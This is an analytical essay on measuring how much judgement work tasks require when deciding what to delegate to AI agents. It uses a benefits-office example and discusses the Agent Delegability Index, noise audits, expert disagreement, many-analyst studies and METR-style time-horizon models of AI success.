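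Exposure and delegability can rank the benefits office's tasks in opposite orders. The table shows the labels that raters would probably choose.

| Task | Exposure to language models | Delegability |
|---|---|---|
| A, computing a payment | None, or only with additional software | Level 3 |
| B, deciding good cause | With additional software | Level 2 |
| C, recommending on the pilot | Direct, or with additional software | Level 2 |

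Task A may have no exposure because a clerk with a spreadsheet already finishes it in moments, so a chatbot cannot halve the time. An agent with access to the payment system could still do the whole task. The analyst in Task C could save days by having a model summarise the pilot's results and draft the recommendation, but would still have to decide what counts as success. An office that delegated its most exposed tasks first might therefore start with Task C, which needs the most judgement. Ranking tasks by delegability gives a more sensible order but puts Tasks B and C at the same level.

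### How the index turns levels into percentages

Of the 18,796 task statements, 25.9% were at level 0, 24.1% at level 1, 47.6% at level 2 and 2.4% at level 3. To score an occupation, Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño gave each task a weight equal to its importance multiplied by its frequency, and adjusted the weights so that they added up to 1. The main score is the total weight of the tasks at level 2 or 3:

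ADI = Σ wₜ × 1[levelₜ ≥ 2]

Here wₜ is the weight of task t, and the bracket equals 1 if the task is at level 2 or above and 0 otherwise. A second score counts only tasks at level 3, and a third uses the models' estimates of the share of working time an agent could take over.

Suppose a post in the benefits office consists of computing payments (weight 0.5, level 3), deciding late claims (weight 0.3, level 2) and interviewing claimants in person (weight 0.2, level 1), and that an agent could take over 95%, 60% and 20% of the time these tasks require. The main score is 0.5 + 0.3 = 80%, and the score for full delegation is 50%. The expected share of time is 0.5 × 95% + 0.3 × 60% + 0.2 × 20%, or about 70%. The main score counts the full weight of late claims, although an officer would still have to finish or check each one.

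Weighted by employment in 146 countries, the main score was 35.2% and the score for full delegation was 2.5%. The expected share of time was 29.5%. The study describes the first two figures as shares of task time, but the task weights come from importance and frequency, so a brief task done every hour can count for more than an occasional one that takes a week.

### Where judgement might show up in the index

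The rating form has eight fields, none of which records judgement: the level, the share of time, the minutes a person needs, the four barriers and the model's confidence. The accountability barrier covers part of what people mean by authority, but a rater has nowhere to note that the instructions leave several outcomes open or that nobody has decided what the outcomes are worth.

If judgement affects the scores, its effect should appear in the difference between partial and full delegation. Managers had the highest main score of any major occupational group, ahead of clerical workers, but very little of managers' work reached level 3. Clerical workers had by far the largest share at that level.

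| Group | Partly or fully delegable | Trust barrier | Accountability barrier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managers | 81.8% | 51.6% | 35.5% |
| Clerical support workers | 78.3% | 18.0% | 10.8% |
| Professionals | 69.9% | 50.2% | 44.8% |

Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño explain the managers' result by saying that "the models leave the decision with a human". This is plausible, because a manager's work often consists of gathering information and then choosing, and an agent can do the gathering. But the ratings fit other explanations equally well. The models flagged a trust barrier for about half of managers' work and an access barrier for 74% of it, so an agent might stop before finishing for reasons unrelated to judgement, such as being unable to persuade a supplier in person or open the company's accounts.

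Task length is another rival explanation. In the study's statistical model, full delegation is most likely for tasks that take a person between 11 and 12 minutes. The log-odds of full delegation depend on the minutes m through the terms 0.87 × ln m − 0.18 × (ln m)², which peak at ln m = 0.87 / (2 × 0.18), or about 2.4. The study suggests that very short tasks are often brief parts of physical or personal work, while long ones combine several steps, including judgement and sign-off, and a single human step keeps the whole task at level 2. But the models that assigned the levels also estimated the minutes, in the same answer, so the curve describes how those models rate long tasks.

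The public ratings would allow a partial test of premise 3, that a judgement score adds information beyond length, stakes and verifiability. Researchers could score a sample of the same tasks on the federal guidelines factor and check whether, among tasks of similar length and with similar barriers, those with high scores are more often rated for partial delegation. Even a clear result would only link judgement to two models' ratings of AI agents. Researchers would need to test AI's actual work to find out whether it makes more mistakes on those tasks.

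### How far the scores depend on the raters

The two models that rated the tasks disagreed on 32.5% of them. The world figure for at least partial delegation is 35.3% with Sonnet's ratings alone and 51.4% with Haiku's. The published figure is close to Sonnet's because the index uses the lower level wherever the two differ. The kappa reported earlier can still be as high as 0.77 because it is weighted, so it penalises a difference of one level far less than a difference of three.

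Each model was fairly consistent when it rated the same tasks again, especially Sonnet, which gave the same level 95% of the time. But when Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño replaced the neutral instruction used for the main ratings with the software's default, which tells the model that it is a coding agent with tools, the share of tasks that Sonnet put at level 2 or above rose from 37.6% to 56.8% on the same 1,500 tasks. A manager who used an AI model to score the office's tasks could get a similar jump by changing only the instruction.

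The human check is weaker than planned. The researchers had registered a design in which three people would each rate 1,500 tasks without seeing the models' answers. Before looking at the results, they replaced it, to save time and money, with one set of ratings for 300 tasks, made by a group that one of the two authors led with the help of students. These raters did not see the models' answers either, and they gave the same level as the models' consensus on 71% of tasks. They put 50 tasks at level 3, but the models put 42 of those at level 2. The people and the models mostly agreed that an agent could do these tasks but disagreed on whether someone had to check the result. An office that has to check the result must keep an officer on the task, so this disagreement makes the figure of 2.5% for full delegation much less certain than it looks.

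Short task descriptions may add to the difficulty. The OECD's *Assessing AI capabilities on occupational tests* describes how 12 computer scientists rated in July 2022 whether AI could carry out 13 tasks from vocational exams. The experts' average confidence ranged from 30% for the most sceptical to 73% for the most optimistic, and they reached no majority on four of the tasks. AI's abilities have changed greatly since then, but the disagreement is still relevant. Most tasks with short descriptions got higher ratings than those with long ones. One instruction asked for a three-dimensional computer model without saying whether the object was a cup or a car. The OECD could not tell whether short descriptions made tasks look easier or whether those tasks really were easier. O*NET usually describes a task in a single sentence, so the same uncertainty applies to ratings based on it.

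Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño stated in advance that a correlation above 0.80 with older exposure scores would mean that their index added little beyond exposure. Across occupations, the correlation was 0.93 with the scores of Eloundou and colleagues and 0.89 with Felten's. The first figure means that exposure accounts for about 86% of the variation in delegability between occupations. The researchers accept that they have not produced a new ranking and argue that the levels and barriers are the useful part. For an office, I think they are right, because single tasks such as A and C can differ sharply on the two measures even when the averages for whole occupations match.

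### Surveys of what people want to delegate

Other studies survey people about how much of a task they would like AI to do. In *Ask Not What AI Can Do, But What AI Should Do*, about five people rated each of 100 tasks in each of two surveys, one about doing the task oneself and one about asking somebody else to do it. The options were no AI (1), AI as an assistant (2), AI in the lead with a person assisting (3), and full automation (4). No task averaged 3.5 or more. Raters agreed very little (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.06 in the personal survey and 0.17 in the other), and they disagreed especially about cleaning the house and breaking up with a partner.

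The answers reflect much more than judgement. Reading a bedtime story to one's child averaged 1.8, while scheduling an important business meeting averaged 3.0. Respondents considered the meeting riskier but found the story far more rewarding. Reading the story involves few difficult choices, but parents still want to do it themselves. Respondents were somewhat less willing to delegate tasks that needed creativity or social skills, while the correlations with expertise and risk were too weak to be statistically reliable. Trust in the AI's ability had the strongest correlation, at 0.52 in the personal survey and 0.59 in the other. This is unsurprising, since the trust question asked whether the AI could reliably complete the task.

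In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) surveyed 289 American adults who had used AI about delegating to AI agents. Each person rated nine of 45 everyday and work scenarios. Trust in the agent was again the strongest predictor of how much people wanted to delegate. People also tended to want more delegation when they expected savings or had used AI for the same task before, and less when they feared that life would become less fulfilling. They wanted to delegate most in travel and communication and least in mental health. Judgement appeared only in one possible reason for refusing automation, "human judgment or oversight". Because that option combined the two, the survey cannot separate a wish for better decisions from a wish for someone to be in charge.

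The study is more useful on the terms of delegation. Wheeler and colleagues distinguish execution (how much the AI does), collaboration (how involved the person stays), leadership (who directs the work) and authority (who can approve or stop it). After controlling for the other factors, how much collaboration people thought a task needed did not predict how much of it they wanted to automate. For example, someone might let an agent find a time for an appointment but insist on approving it before the agent books. However, only 8.8% of the written answers explicitly asked for review, approval or another form of final control. The researchers asked only people who wanted at least some automation, so those most worried about control may be missing.

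### The Human Agency Scale

Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025), in *Future of Work with AI Agents*, compared workers' views with those of AI experts on a single scale. Their Human Agency Scale has five levels:

- H1: the AI agent handles the task entirely on its own.
- H2: the agent needs minimal human input for the best results.
- H3: the agent and the person work as equal partners and do better together than either would alone.
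- H4: the agent needs human input to complete the task successfully.
- H5: the agent cannot function without continuous human involvement.

In the first half of 2025, 1,500 workers rated tasks from their own jobs, and 52 AI experts rated the same 844 tasks. The two groups chose the same level of human involvement for only 26.9% of tasks. On 47.5%, workers wanted more than the experts considered necessary. Workers also rated how much they wanted AI to do each task for them, and these ratings had a correlation of only 0.17 with the experts' ratings of what AI could do. An office would therefore learn little about what AI can handle from a survey of staff preferences, though it might well learn where staff would resist.

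The scale seems closer to judgement than exposure does, and some evidence supports a link. When Shao and colleagues matched the tasks to general work skills, decision-making and judging quality were among the ten skills for which experts thought human involvement mattered most. But the tasks at H5 stood out mainly for communication between people and, in the experts' ratings, for specialist knowledge. The experts also agreed only moderately with one another (alpha = 0.51). Shao and colleagues report the workers' answers as the level they wanted, but the question asked how much collaboration "would be needed" to complete the task effectively, so some workers may have rated what the task requires and others what they would like.

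These measures can diverge widely for mathematicians. In the study by Eloundou and colleagues, GPT-4 rated all of mathematicians' tasks as directly exposed. In Shao's study, mathematicians were one of only two occupations for which the experts' most common rating was H5. Both ratings could be right if a model saves mathematicians a lot of time but cannot do the work without them. Little more than a year after the experts gave their ratings, AI agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem described earlier. The correct H level for proving theorems has presumably fallen a long way since then, but the task requires as little judgement as it did in 2025.

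All ratings of what AI can do go out of date in this way. Eloundou's raters had to assume a model that could take in only 2,000 words at a time, and the Agent Delegability Index describes the agents of October 2026. An office can still use the indices as a first filter, because they show which tasks current software could plausibly do and which barriers to investigate. A judgement score has to come from reading the task's rules and goals, and it should stay the same when the office buys a better model.

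### What an average hides

Averaging over an occupation hides the differences between tasks that matter most for delegation. Payroll clerks score 100% on the Agent Delegability Index, even though only 16.1% of their work, by weight, is at level 3 and a person must still do or check something in the rest. Averages can also give odd results. Eloundou and colleagues mention that barbers came out as fairly exposed when minor tasks counted as much as cutting hair.

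Jobs also change while their titles stay the same. In an earlier version of their paper, Autor and colleagues estimated that changes in tasks within occupations of the same name explained more than half of the shift in demand for educated workers that computerisation caused. If an office gives Task A to software, its benefits officers will spend more of their week on late claims. Their work will require more judgement on average, but an index that still uses the old mix of tasks will not reflect the change. Comparisons between countries have a similar weakness. The Agent Delegability Index applies American task descriptions everywhere, so a benefits clerk in Burundi has the same score as one in Singapore, even if one works from a database and the other from paper files.

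Rating single tasks solves only part of the problem, because each rating covers cases that need different amounts of judgement. If nine late claims in ten come with a hospital letter that settles the matter, level 2 understates what an agent could do with most of the files, and level 3 would be reckless for the rest. To find out which files leave room for more than one answer, the office would have to look at decisions on individual claims, preferably by several officers who had each read the same file.

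## Disagreement between experts as a measure of judgement

Suppose the benefits office gives the same 40 late claims to five experienced officers, who decide each one independently. All five will probably accept the claimant whose hospital letter covers the whole period, but they may split three to two over the claimant who says the notice never arrived. The office could use the size of these splits as its judgement score, because whether competent people agree on a claim presumably depends on whether the rules and evidence settle it or leave room for judgement.

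For yes-or-no decisions, a simple score is the share of pairs of officers who disagree. If k of n officers accept a claim, that share is 2k(n − k) / (n(n − 1)). With five officers, it is 0 when they are unanimous, 0.4 when they split four to one and 0.6 when they split three to two. If they are unanimous on 30 of 40 files, split four to one on six and split three to two on four, the average for the task is (6 × 0.4 + 4 × 0.6) / 40, or 0.12. Rating a written description gives the task only one level, but with this exercise the office also learns which ten files its officers disagreed about. The exercise takes 200 decisions, though the office can use old files and finish before it delegates any new ones.

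### The noise audit

Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein made this kind of exercise well known with their 2021 book *Noise*. Noise is unwanted variation between judgements of the same case, and a noise audit measures it. As Kahneman explains in Nesterak's *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*, an organisation writes realistic cases, gives them to employees who do interchangeable work, and asks each employee for a precise answer, such as a sum of money. Nobody needs to know the right answer, because the audit measures only how much the answers vary.

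Kahneman's interest in noise began with an audit at an insurance company, where underwriters set premiums for the same invented customers. Executives expected two underwriters to differ by about 10%. strategy+business' *How noisy is your company* reports that the actual figures were 55% for underwriters and 43% for the staff who assess claims. If one underwriter quotes £725 for a policy and another quotes £1,275, they differ by 55% of their average. Kahneman called these "very routine, standard cases" in an interview quoted in Conversable Economist's *Bias Has Been Overestimated at the Expense of Noise* (2019). A manager might therefore have classed this work as routine.

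The best-known figures on sentencing come from interviews with 264 US federal judges in 1979, reported in *Sentence Decisionmaking* (Clancy, Bartolomeo and colleagues, 1981). *Bias Is a Big Problem. But So Is 'Noise'* (Kahneman, 2021) says that 208 judges chose sentences for the same 16 cases, which described the offence (for example, robbery or fraud, violent or not) and the defendant. Next Big Idea Club's *Noise* reports that the average sentence was seven years and that two randomly chosen judges differed by 3.5 years. Some of this gap may come from different guesses about missing facts, because a short description leaves out much of what a judge learns at a hearing.

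Kahneman and his co-authors divide system noise, their term for noise between people, into level noise and pattern noise. *Noise is an underrecognized problem in medical decision making* (Dlugos, Mazwi and colleagues, 2025) defines level noise as variation in how severe or lenient people are on average. It defines pattern noise as variation in how they respond to particular cases, for example when a generally lenient judge is harsh on fraud. Part of pattern noise is stable, and the rest is occasion noise, which comes from passing influences such as tiredness.

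A small example shows how to separate the components. Three officers score the strength of two claimants' excuses out of 10.

| | Illness | Lost notice | Officer's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officer 1 | 10 | 6 | 8 |
| Officer 2 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Officer 3 | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Average | 7 | 5 | 6 |

The squared level noise is the variance of the officers' averages, (4 + 0 + 4) / 3, or 2.67. If the officers differed only in leniency, Officer 1 would have given 9 and 7, Officer 2 would have given 7 and 5, and Officer 3 would have given 5 and 3. Four of the six actual scores differ from these by one point, so the squared pattern noise is 4/6, or 0.67. The two add up to 3.33, the average variance of the scores within each file. Because each officer scored each file only once, the office cannot tell whether Officer 1 takes illness more seriously than the others or would have given a different score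 the next day.

Slides from the National Academies describe pattern noise as the largest component. Court records are consistent with this. Anderson, Kling and Stith, in *Measuring Interjudge Sentencing Disparity*, compared the average sentences that judges gave across similar caseloads, which measures only level noise. In 1986–87, two typical judges differed by about 17%, or 4.9 months, whereas two judges sentencing the same case in the earlier interviews differed by about half the average sentence. The two studies used different kinds of cases, but large pattern noise would produce the gap between these results, because a judge's harsh and lenient sentences partly cancel out in an average.

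Clearer rules can reduce noise. Federal sentencing guidelines narrowed the gap in average sentences to about 11% in their early years. The guidelines became advisory in 2005. Kahneman told Nesterak that noise then returned to roughly its previous level and that judges were happier.

### Bias, noise and total error

When a question has a true answer, we can calculate how much noise contributes to error. Suppose five officers estimate a claimant's weekly income from incomplete records as £80, £90, £100, £110 and £120, and the true figure is £90.

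Call one estimate x, the average estimate m and the true value t. Each error then has two parts:

x − t = (x − m) + (m − t)

Squaring both sides gives (x − m)² + (m − t)² + 2(x − m)(m − t). The last term disappears on averaging over the officers, because their deviations from their own average cancel out. This leaves the error identity:

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

In the example, the average estimate is 100, so bias is 10 and bias² is 100. The deviations from the average are −20, −10, 0, 10 and 20, and the mean of their squares is 200, which is noise². The errors are −10, 0, 10, 20 and 30, and the mean of their squares is 300, the sum of bias² and noise².

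A noise audit would show the office the 200 due to noise but not the 100 due to bias, because calculating the bias requires the true income. If all five officers had estimated £120, noise would have been zero, but the mean squared error would have been 900 instead of 300. An office that took their agreement as a sign of accuracy would have been more confident in the worse set of estimates. Averaging the original five estimates would remove the noise but leave a squared error of 100, since using a panel reduces noise but not bias.

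The identity also treats an overestimate and an equally large underestimate as equally bad, which may not suit an office that considers underpaying a claimant worse than overpaying one. It applies only where a true value exists. Dlugos and colleagues distinguish predictive judgements, which aim at such a value, from evaluative ones, such as matching a sentence to the severity of a crime. An underdetermined Task B file has no equivalent of the £90, but a refused claimant can still object that another officer would have accepted the same excuse.

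### Many analysts, one dataset

Research teams have run something close to a noise audit on work that resembles Task C. Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, summarise three large studies in which independent teams tested the same claims on the same data:

- 29 teams used one set of football data to test whether referees gave more red cards to darker-skinned players, and disagreed about the size of the effect and whether it was statistically significant.
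- 73 teams tested whether immigration reduces support for social policies, and disagreed about whether the effect was positive or negative.
- 164 finance teams tested six hypotheses about market quality, and their results varied about as much between teams as the statistical uncertainty within a single analysis.

The finance study took 343 researchers the equivalent of 27 years of work. Gao and Xiao ran a similar exercise with 150 AI agents and share-trading data for 2015–2024, which makes the sources of disagreement easier to trace. When the agents estimated the yearly trend in trading volume, those that measured volume in dollars typically found a rise of 6.1% a year, and those that counted shares found a fall of 4.6%. This choice accounted for 95% of the variation in their answers. The hypothesis referred to "volume" without specifying dollars or shares, so most of the disagreement came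 from a rule gap that one extra sentence could have closed.

An analyst working on the pilot programme would face similar choices, such as whether to count missed deadlines or claimants who lost money by missing them. Two careful analysts could make opposite recommendations because they answered different questions.

### Experts who grade AI's work

Evaluations of AI are a newer source of evidence, because several experts often grade the same piece of work. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that OpenAI built from the work of professionals in 44 occupations. For 220 of the tasks, experts in the relevant occupation compared unlabelled work by an AI model and a professional. Each grader's choice was scored 1 for the AI's work, 0 for the professional's and 0.5 for a tie. Agreement between two graders was 1 minus the difference between their scores, so it was 0.5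 when one chose a tie and the other had a preference.

Average agreement between the experts was 70.8%. Two graders tossing coins would average 50%, and two picking one of the three answers at random would average about 56%, so the experts were closer to chance than to perfect agreement. An automated grader agreed with the experts 65.7% of the time.

These figures are a poor measure of how much judgement the tasks require. Agreement was highest for the weakest models, whose work was easier to tell from a professional's. As models improve, graders will disagree more about which work is better, even if the task stays the same. Experts also considered style and formatting, so two of them could agree that both spreadsheets were correct but prefer different ones.

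*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) examines a medical test in which doctors judged whether an AI's answer met a stated criterion. Doctors disagreed in 22.5% of 29,511 cases. They judged the criterion met about 77% of the time, so two doctors guessing at that rate would disagree in 2 × 0.77 × 0.23, or about 35%, of cases. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is therefore about 0.36. This figure is approximate because a few cases had more than two graders.

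Differences in the doctors' overall leniency explained only 2.4% of the variation in their verdicts, and differences between the criteria explained 15.8%. Borgohain and Mariathas treat the remaining 81.8% as pattern and occasion noise. That overstates the noise, because the remainder also includes real differences in quality between the AI's answers.

### Four causes of disagreement

Officers may disagree about a late claim for at least four reasons. One may have missed a page (carelessness), or the file may lack a fact that they guess differently (missing information). They may interpret "serious illness" differently (vague instructions), or they may disagree about how bad it is to refuse a claimant with a good excuse (differing values). The office can distinguish these causes by asking officers to decide the same file again, giving them more information and having them discuss the file.

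| Cause | Deciding again after some months | Adding information | Discussion | Judgement demand? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | Answers often change | Little effect | Usually corrects the mistake | No |
| Missing information | Guesses may change | Brings answers together | Little effect without new facts | Only if nobody can find the facts |
| Vague instructions | Answers mostly stay the same | Little effect | Can lead to a shared definition | Yes |
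| Differing values | Answers mostly stay the same | Little effect | Clarifies the difference but may not end it | Yes |

Professionals are often less consistent when they repeat a decision than they would expect. *Direct Uncertainty Prediction for Medical Second Opinions* (Raghu, Blumer and colleagues, 2018) cites a study of tuberculosis diagnosis in which radiologists disagreed with their colleagues 25% of the time and with themselves 20% of the time. Most of the disagreement between colleagues could therefore have come from individual radiologists' own inconsistency. Dlugos and colleagues describe a survey that asked surgeons about the same 19 cases twice. At least a fifth of the answers changed in 12 of the cases.

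An officer who thinks a file is finely balanced may accept the claim in March and refuse it in June, with a reasonable explanation each time, so a changed answer does not prove carelessness. The office should ask for reasons as well as answers. The reasons can show whether the officer overlooked a letter, which is a mistake, or noticed it both times and gave it different weight, which may mean that the rule does not settle the file.

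The medical test gives some evidence that experts disagree more when a question is missing information. A separate group of doctors had labelled many of the questions by type of uncertainty. Doctors disagreed in 28.0% of cases where the question lacked context or was ambiguously worded, compared with 13.2% of cases with no uncertainty. They disagreed in 13.4% of cases where medicine offered no clear answer, almost the same as with no uncertainty.

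This result counts against using disagreement to find underdetermined decisions. But the doctors were grading an AI's answers, not treating patients. They might agree that a good answer should admit the uncertainty and still disagree about what they would prescribe. Borgohain and Mariathas also found that the labels explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, so the labels poorly predict disagreement in any single case.

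In *Judgment Sieve*, Chen and Zhang (2023) tested one remedy for ambiguity (how unsure each rater was) and another for disagreement (how far raters differed from one another). Members of the public rated the similarity of word pairs and the toxicity of online comments, using an annotation tool that recorded both ambiguity and disagreement. Extra context reduced ambiguity in the most ambiguous tenth of cases by 21.4% for word pairs and 25.7% for comments. Guidelines from group discussion reduced disagreement in the most disputed tenth by 22.2% and 11.2% respectively.

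Applying the same remedy to every item worked less well. When Chen and Zhang added context to all items, disagreement rose by 2.06% for word pairs and 3.54% for comments. People who lack context may stay near the middle of a scale and take sides only once they know more. An office that tries these remedies should also have officers decide some disputed files again without one, because files chosen for extreme disagreement tend to show less of it the second time even without a remedy.

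Discussion can produce a guideline for later officers to apply, but people can also reach agreement by deferring to the most senior person in the room. Gao and Xiao observed something similar among their AI agents. Written reviews by other agents barely changed the spread of results. After the agents read the five top-rated reports, the spread fell by 80–99% among agents that settled on the same kind of measure. But 87% of those using dollar volume switched to share volume, while 68% of those using share volume switched to dollar volume, which suggests that the agents were copying rather than being persuaded.

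Disagreement is good evidence that a task requires judgement only if it remains after the office has corrected mistakes and supplied the available facts. Suppose this work resolves the six files on which the officers split four to one and leaves the four on which they split three to two. The score for late claims then falls from 0.12 to 4 × 0.6 / 40, or 0.06, because half the original score came from problems the office could fix without making a policy decision.

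### Predicting disagreement from the case

Having five officers read every new claim would be too expensive. An office would prefer software that predicts from the file whether officers would disagree, so that the AI could pass those disputed claims to a person. Raghu and colleagues built such a system for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that doctors grade from 1 to 5 using photographs of the retina. Patients at grade 3 or above need a specialist. On more than 20% of the images, doctors disagreed about whether the patient had reached grade 3.

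The researchers compared two methods of predicting disagreement between doctors. The indirect method trained a model to predict the doctors' grades and then calculated how spread out the predicted grades were. The direct method trained a model to predict disagreement itself. They scored both with the AUC, the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen disputed case above a randomly chosen undisputed one. An AUC of 50% is no better than chance. The direct method reached 78.1%, and the best version of the indirect method reached 76.6%.

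Raghu and colleagues also proved that the indirect method is biased when doctors have information that the model lacks. For example, two patients might have identical photographs but different medical histories. If every doctor gives the first patient grade 1 and the second grade 3, the doctors don't disagree about either patient. A model given only the photographs predicts a 50% chance of each grade, from which the indirect method calculates a disagreement of 1 − (0.5² + 0.5²), or 0.5. The direct method is trained on the disagreement recorded for each patient, so it correctly predicts zero. The same problem could arise in a benefits office if officers had listened to a claimant's phone call that was not in the file.

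Three doctors discussed each image in a smaller set and reached a consensus diagnosis. The direct method predicted where the majority of individual grades would differ from that consensus, with an AUC of about 81%. It ranked the images by that difference about as well as five doctors' grades would have. In this setting, predicted disagreement was a useful guide to error, which an office needs when deciding which cases to defer.

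Disagreement between the doctors did not measure how much judgement the task required. One example in the study shows two images. Every doctor graded the first image 1, while their grades for the second varied widely. After discussion, they agreed on a grade of 1 for both. The second image was harder to read, but there is no sign that it left the doctors a choice between permissible answers.

Later attempts on less structured work have done worse. Borgohain and Mariathas tried to predict disagreement in the medical test from features such as the length of the answer and the wording of the criterion, and reached an AUC of only 58%. When they used numerical representations of the text's meaning, the AUC was 48.5%, no better than chance. They suggest that disagreement is easier to predict for standardised images than for open-ended questions, and a claimant's letter is more like the questions.

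Poor labels could also explain the low scores. About 94% of the cases had only two graders. If five officers would split three to two on a file, two of them chosen at random will agree 40% of the time, and a dataset with two graders will then record the file as undisputed. A model trained on such labels learns from many wrong examples, so the low scores do not show that an office with five decisions per file would fail too.

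### When disagreement misleads

People with the same training can agree and be wrong. Raghu and colleagues note that individual doctors tended to give lower retinopathy grades than the consensus. If every doctor who sees an image shares this tendency, they may all fail to refer a patient at risk of going blind, and their decisions will show no disagreement. Likewise, five officers trained on the same faulty manual might refuse every claimant who cannot prove that a notice never arrived. The office would record perfect agreement and conclude that the task needs no judgement.

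An office can look for shared mistakes by including people with different training, such as an officer from another branch or a lawyer who represents claimants. If the outsiders reach different answers, the office should check whether they or its own officers have misunderstood the rule. If the true answer later becomes known, the office can also compare it with the officers' agreed answer.

People can also disagree a lot when nothing important depends on the answer. Chen and Zhang's volunteers disagreed about how similar two words are, and five officers would probably choose five different pictures for the office calendar. Kahneman doesn't count such disagreement as noise, since he sees no reason to want film reviewers to be identical. Choosing the pictures requires judgement, but a poor choice would do almost no harm, so the office can leave it to an AI system.

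Kahneman sees high disagreement between experts as a reason to consider replacing them, which is a more serious problem for the everyday rule that such tasks should stay with people. In Contagious' *Expert Perspectives*, he says of the insurance company that with differences that large "you may not need underwriters at all". If the premium depends mainly on which underwriter picks up the file, the company is paying for expertise that its customers do not reliably receive. Kahneman told Nesterak that an organisation could use a rule or an algorithm instead for relatively simple judgements. One example is the Apgar score, a short checklist for assessing newborn babies that almost eliminates noise among doctors.

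Both conclusions can be right, depending on why the officers disagree, and a disagreement score of 0.12 does not show the reason. If they disagree because they are tired or overlook letters, a consistent system could treat claimants more fairly, unless its own bias cancels the benefit. If they disagree because the office has never decided how to weigh illness against carelessness, a consistent system would apply one answer to everyone, even though nobody chose it.

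### Variation between AI runs

AI agents could make these exercises far cheaper. Gao and Xiao spent $1,558 and about 25 hours on theirs. An office might be tempted to have an AI system decide the same 40 files five times and use the differences between runs as the judgement score.

The main difficulty is that the spread depends heavily on the model. Gao and Xiao's 150 agents used two of Anthropic's Claude models, and 60 of them measured trading volume in shares. When 35 agents using OpenAI's models took the same test, 34 chose shares. The interquartile range, the width of the middle half of the results, fell from 10.7 to 1.7 percentage points a year. The question was equally vague for both groups, but a researcher who saw only the second would have thought it nearly settled.

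AI agents also explored fewer approaches than people. All 150 estimated a trend with the same basic statistical method, whereas 58% of the human teams in the earlier finance study used an approach based on relative changes. Gao and Xiao accept that the wording of their instructions may have encouraged this. Even so, the results suggest that repeated runs of one model resemble a group of officers with the same training.

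Researchers can widen the spread by varying the instructions. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) varied both the underlying model and the framing of the prompt to produce large groups of AI analysts. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) gave agents different personas and reproduced 72% of the ideological gap between the results of 42 human teams that had analysed the same immigration data. The researchers could calculate that figure only because they already had the human results. An office with a new task would not know which personas to use or how much weight to give their disagreement.

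AI agents are more useful for finding the choices a task leaves open. After their first experiment, Gao and Xiao stopped comparing repeated runs and asked one agent to list every choice an analyst could make in a published study. A second agent judged which options were defensible, and a third ran the analysis with combinations of them. Across ten studies, the first agent listed 1,857 options, of which the second rated 952 valid, 624 questionable and 281 invalid. The cost ranged from $28 to $96 per study.

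The researchers then calculated how often each study's conclusion held across the valid combinations. One study's conclusion held in 58% of the analyses that used the published definition of the outcome and in 2% of those that used an alternative. Comparing these percentages shows how much the conclusion depends on that particular choice, which counting disagreements would not show.

The benefits office could adapt this method for late claims. An AI system could list the defensible readings of "good cause" and work out the result for each file under each reading. If every reading leads to acceptance, the file requires little judgement, even though the rule is open to interpretation. If the result depends on the meaning of "serious illness", officers have a specific question to answer. Experienced officers would still need to check the list, because the AI system might reject or miss a reading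 that a court would accept.

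## Whether judgement scores predict how often AI fails

An office that has scored its late claims for judgement, either by reading the rule or by counting split decisions, does not yet know whether AI will handle them badly. The part of premise 2 about how often AI errs should be the easiest to test, because the test requires only a set of scored tasks and a record of which ones an AI system got wrong. No published study appears to have tested it properly, though several have tested something close.

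### What a proper test needs

Raters have to fix the scores before anyone runs the AI, because a rater who knows that a system failed at a task can easily find a reason why the task needed judgement. The people who grade the results should not know the scores, or whether a person or an AI system did the work. As premise 3 requires, the researchers also have to check how much the scores add to predictions based on properties that are easier to measure, mainly the task's length, verifiability and familiarity (how much similar work was in the AI's training data).

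One way to make this check is to model the probability of success, s:

ln(s / (1 − s)) = a − b₁ ln t + b₂V + b₃F − b₄J

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, V is the task's verifiability, F is its familiarity and J is its judgement score. Researchers estimate a and the four b's from the results. If premise 3 is true, b₄ is above zero, and the model predicts success better with J than without it on tasks not used in the estimation. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) allows any method of relating AI success to task length, as long as researchers evaluate the result on such held-out data. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, checks its models by leaving out one family of similar tasks at a time and predicting the results for that family.

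METR's own model uses only length. For each AI system it estimates h, the length of task on which the system succeeds half the time, and β, which determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer:

s = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

If h is eight hours and β is 0.7, the system should succeed on about 81% of one-hour tasks. But length is hard to estimate. METR found that about 80% of its researchers' estimates were within a factor of four of the true length, so a task labelled as one hour could easily take 15 minutes or four hours. The expected success rate would be 92% at 15 minutes and 62% at four hours. Raters who notice that a task is longer than its label suggests may give it a high judgement score, which will then seem to predict failure only because it corrects for the error in length. A small positive b₄ would therefore be weak evidence that judgement itself predicts failure.

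The test also needs many tasks. Suppose an AI system succeeds on 80% of tasks with low judgement scores and 70% of those with high scores. With 100 tasks in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −2 to 22 percentage points, so the researchers could not rule out zero difference. They would need about 290 tasks in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a true 10-point difference. METR's whole suite had about 230 tasks in March 2026.

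### Formulas against experts

The oldest evidence against premise 2 comes from psychology. In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), Paul Meehl compared clinical prediction, in which an expert studies information about a person and forms an opinion, with statistical prediction, in which a formula or table combines the information by a fixed rule. He found about 20 studies comparing the two on outcomes such as success in training, parole violation and recovery from mental illness. In all but possibly one, the formulas did at least as well as the experts.

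William Grove and colleagues repeated the comparison on a larger scale in *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (2000), a meta-analysis of 136 studies in medicine and psychology. The formulas were clearly more accurate in 63 studies, the experts in eight, and the two were about equal in the other 65. On average the formulas were about 10% more accurate. Their advantage did not depend on the kind of forecast or on how experienced the experts were, but it was larger when the experts had interviewed the person.

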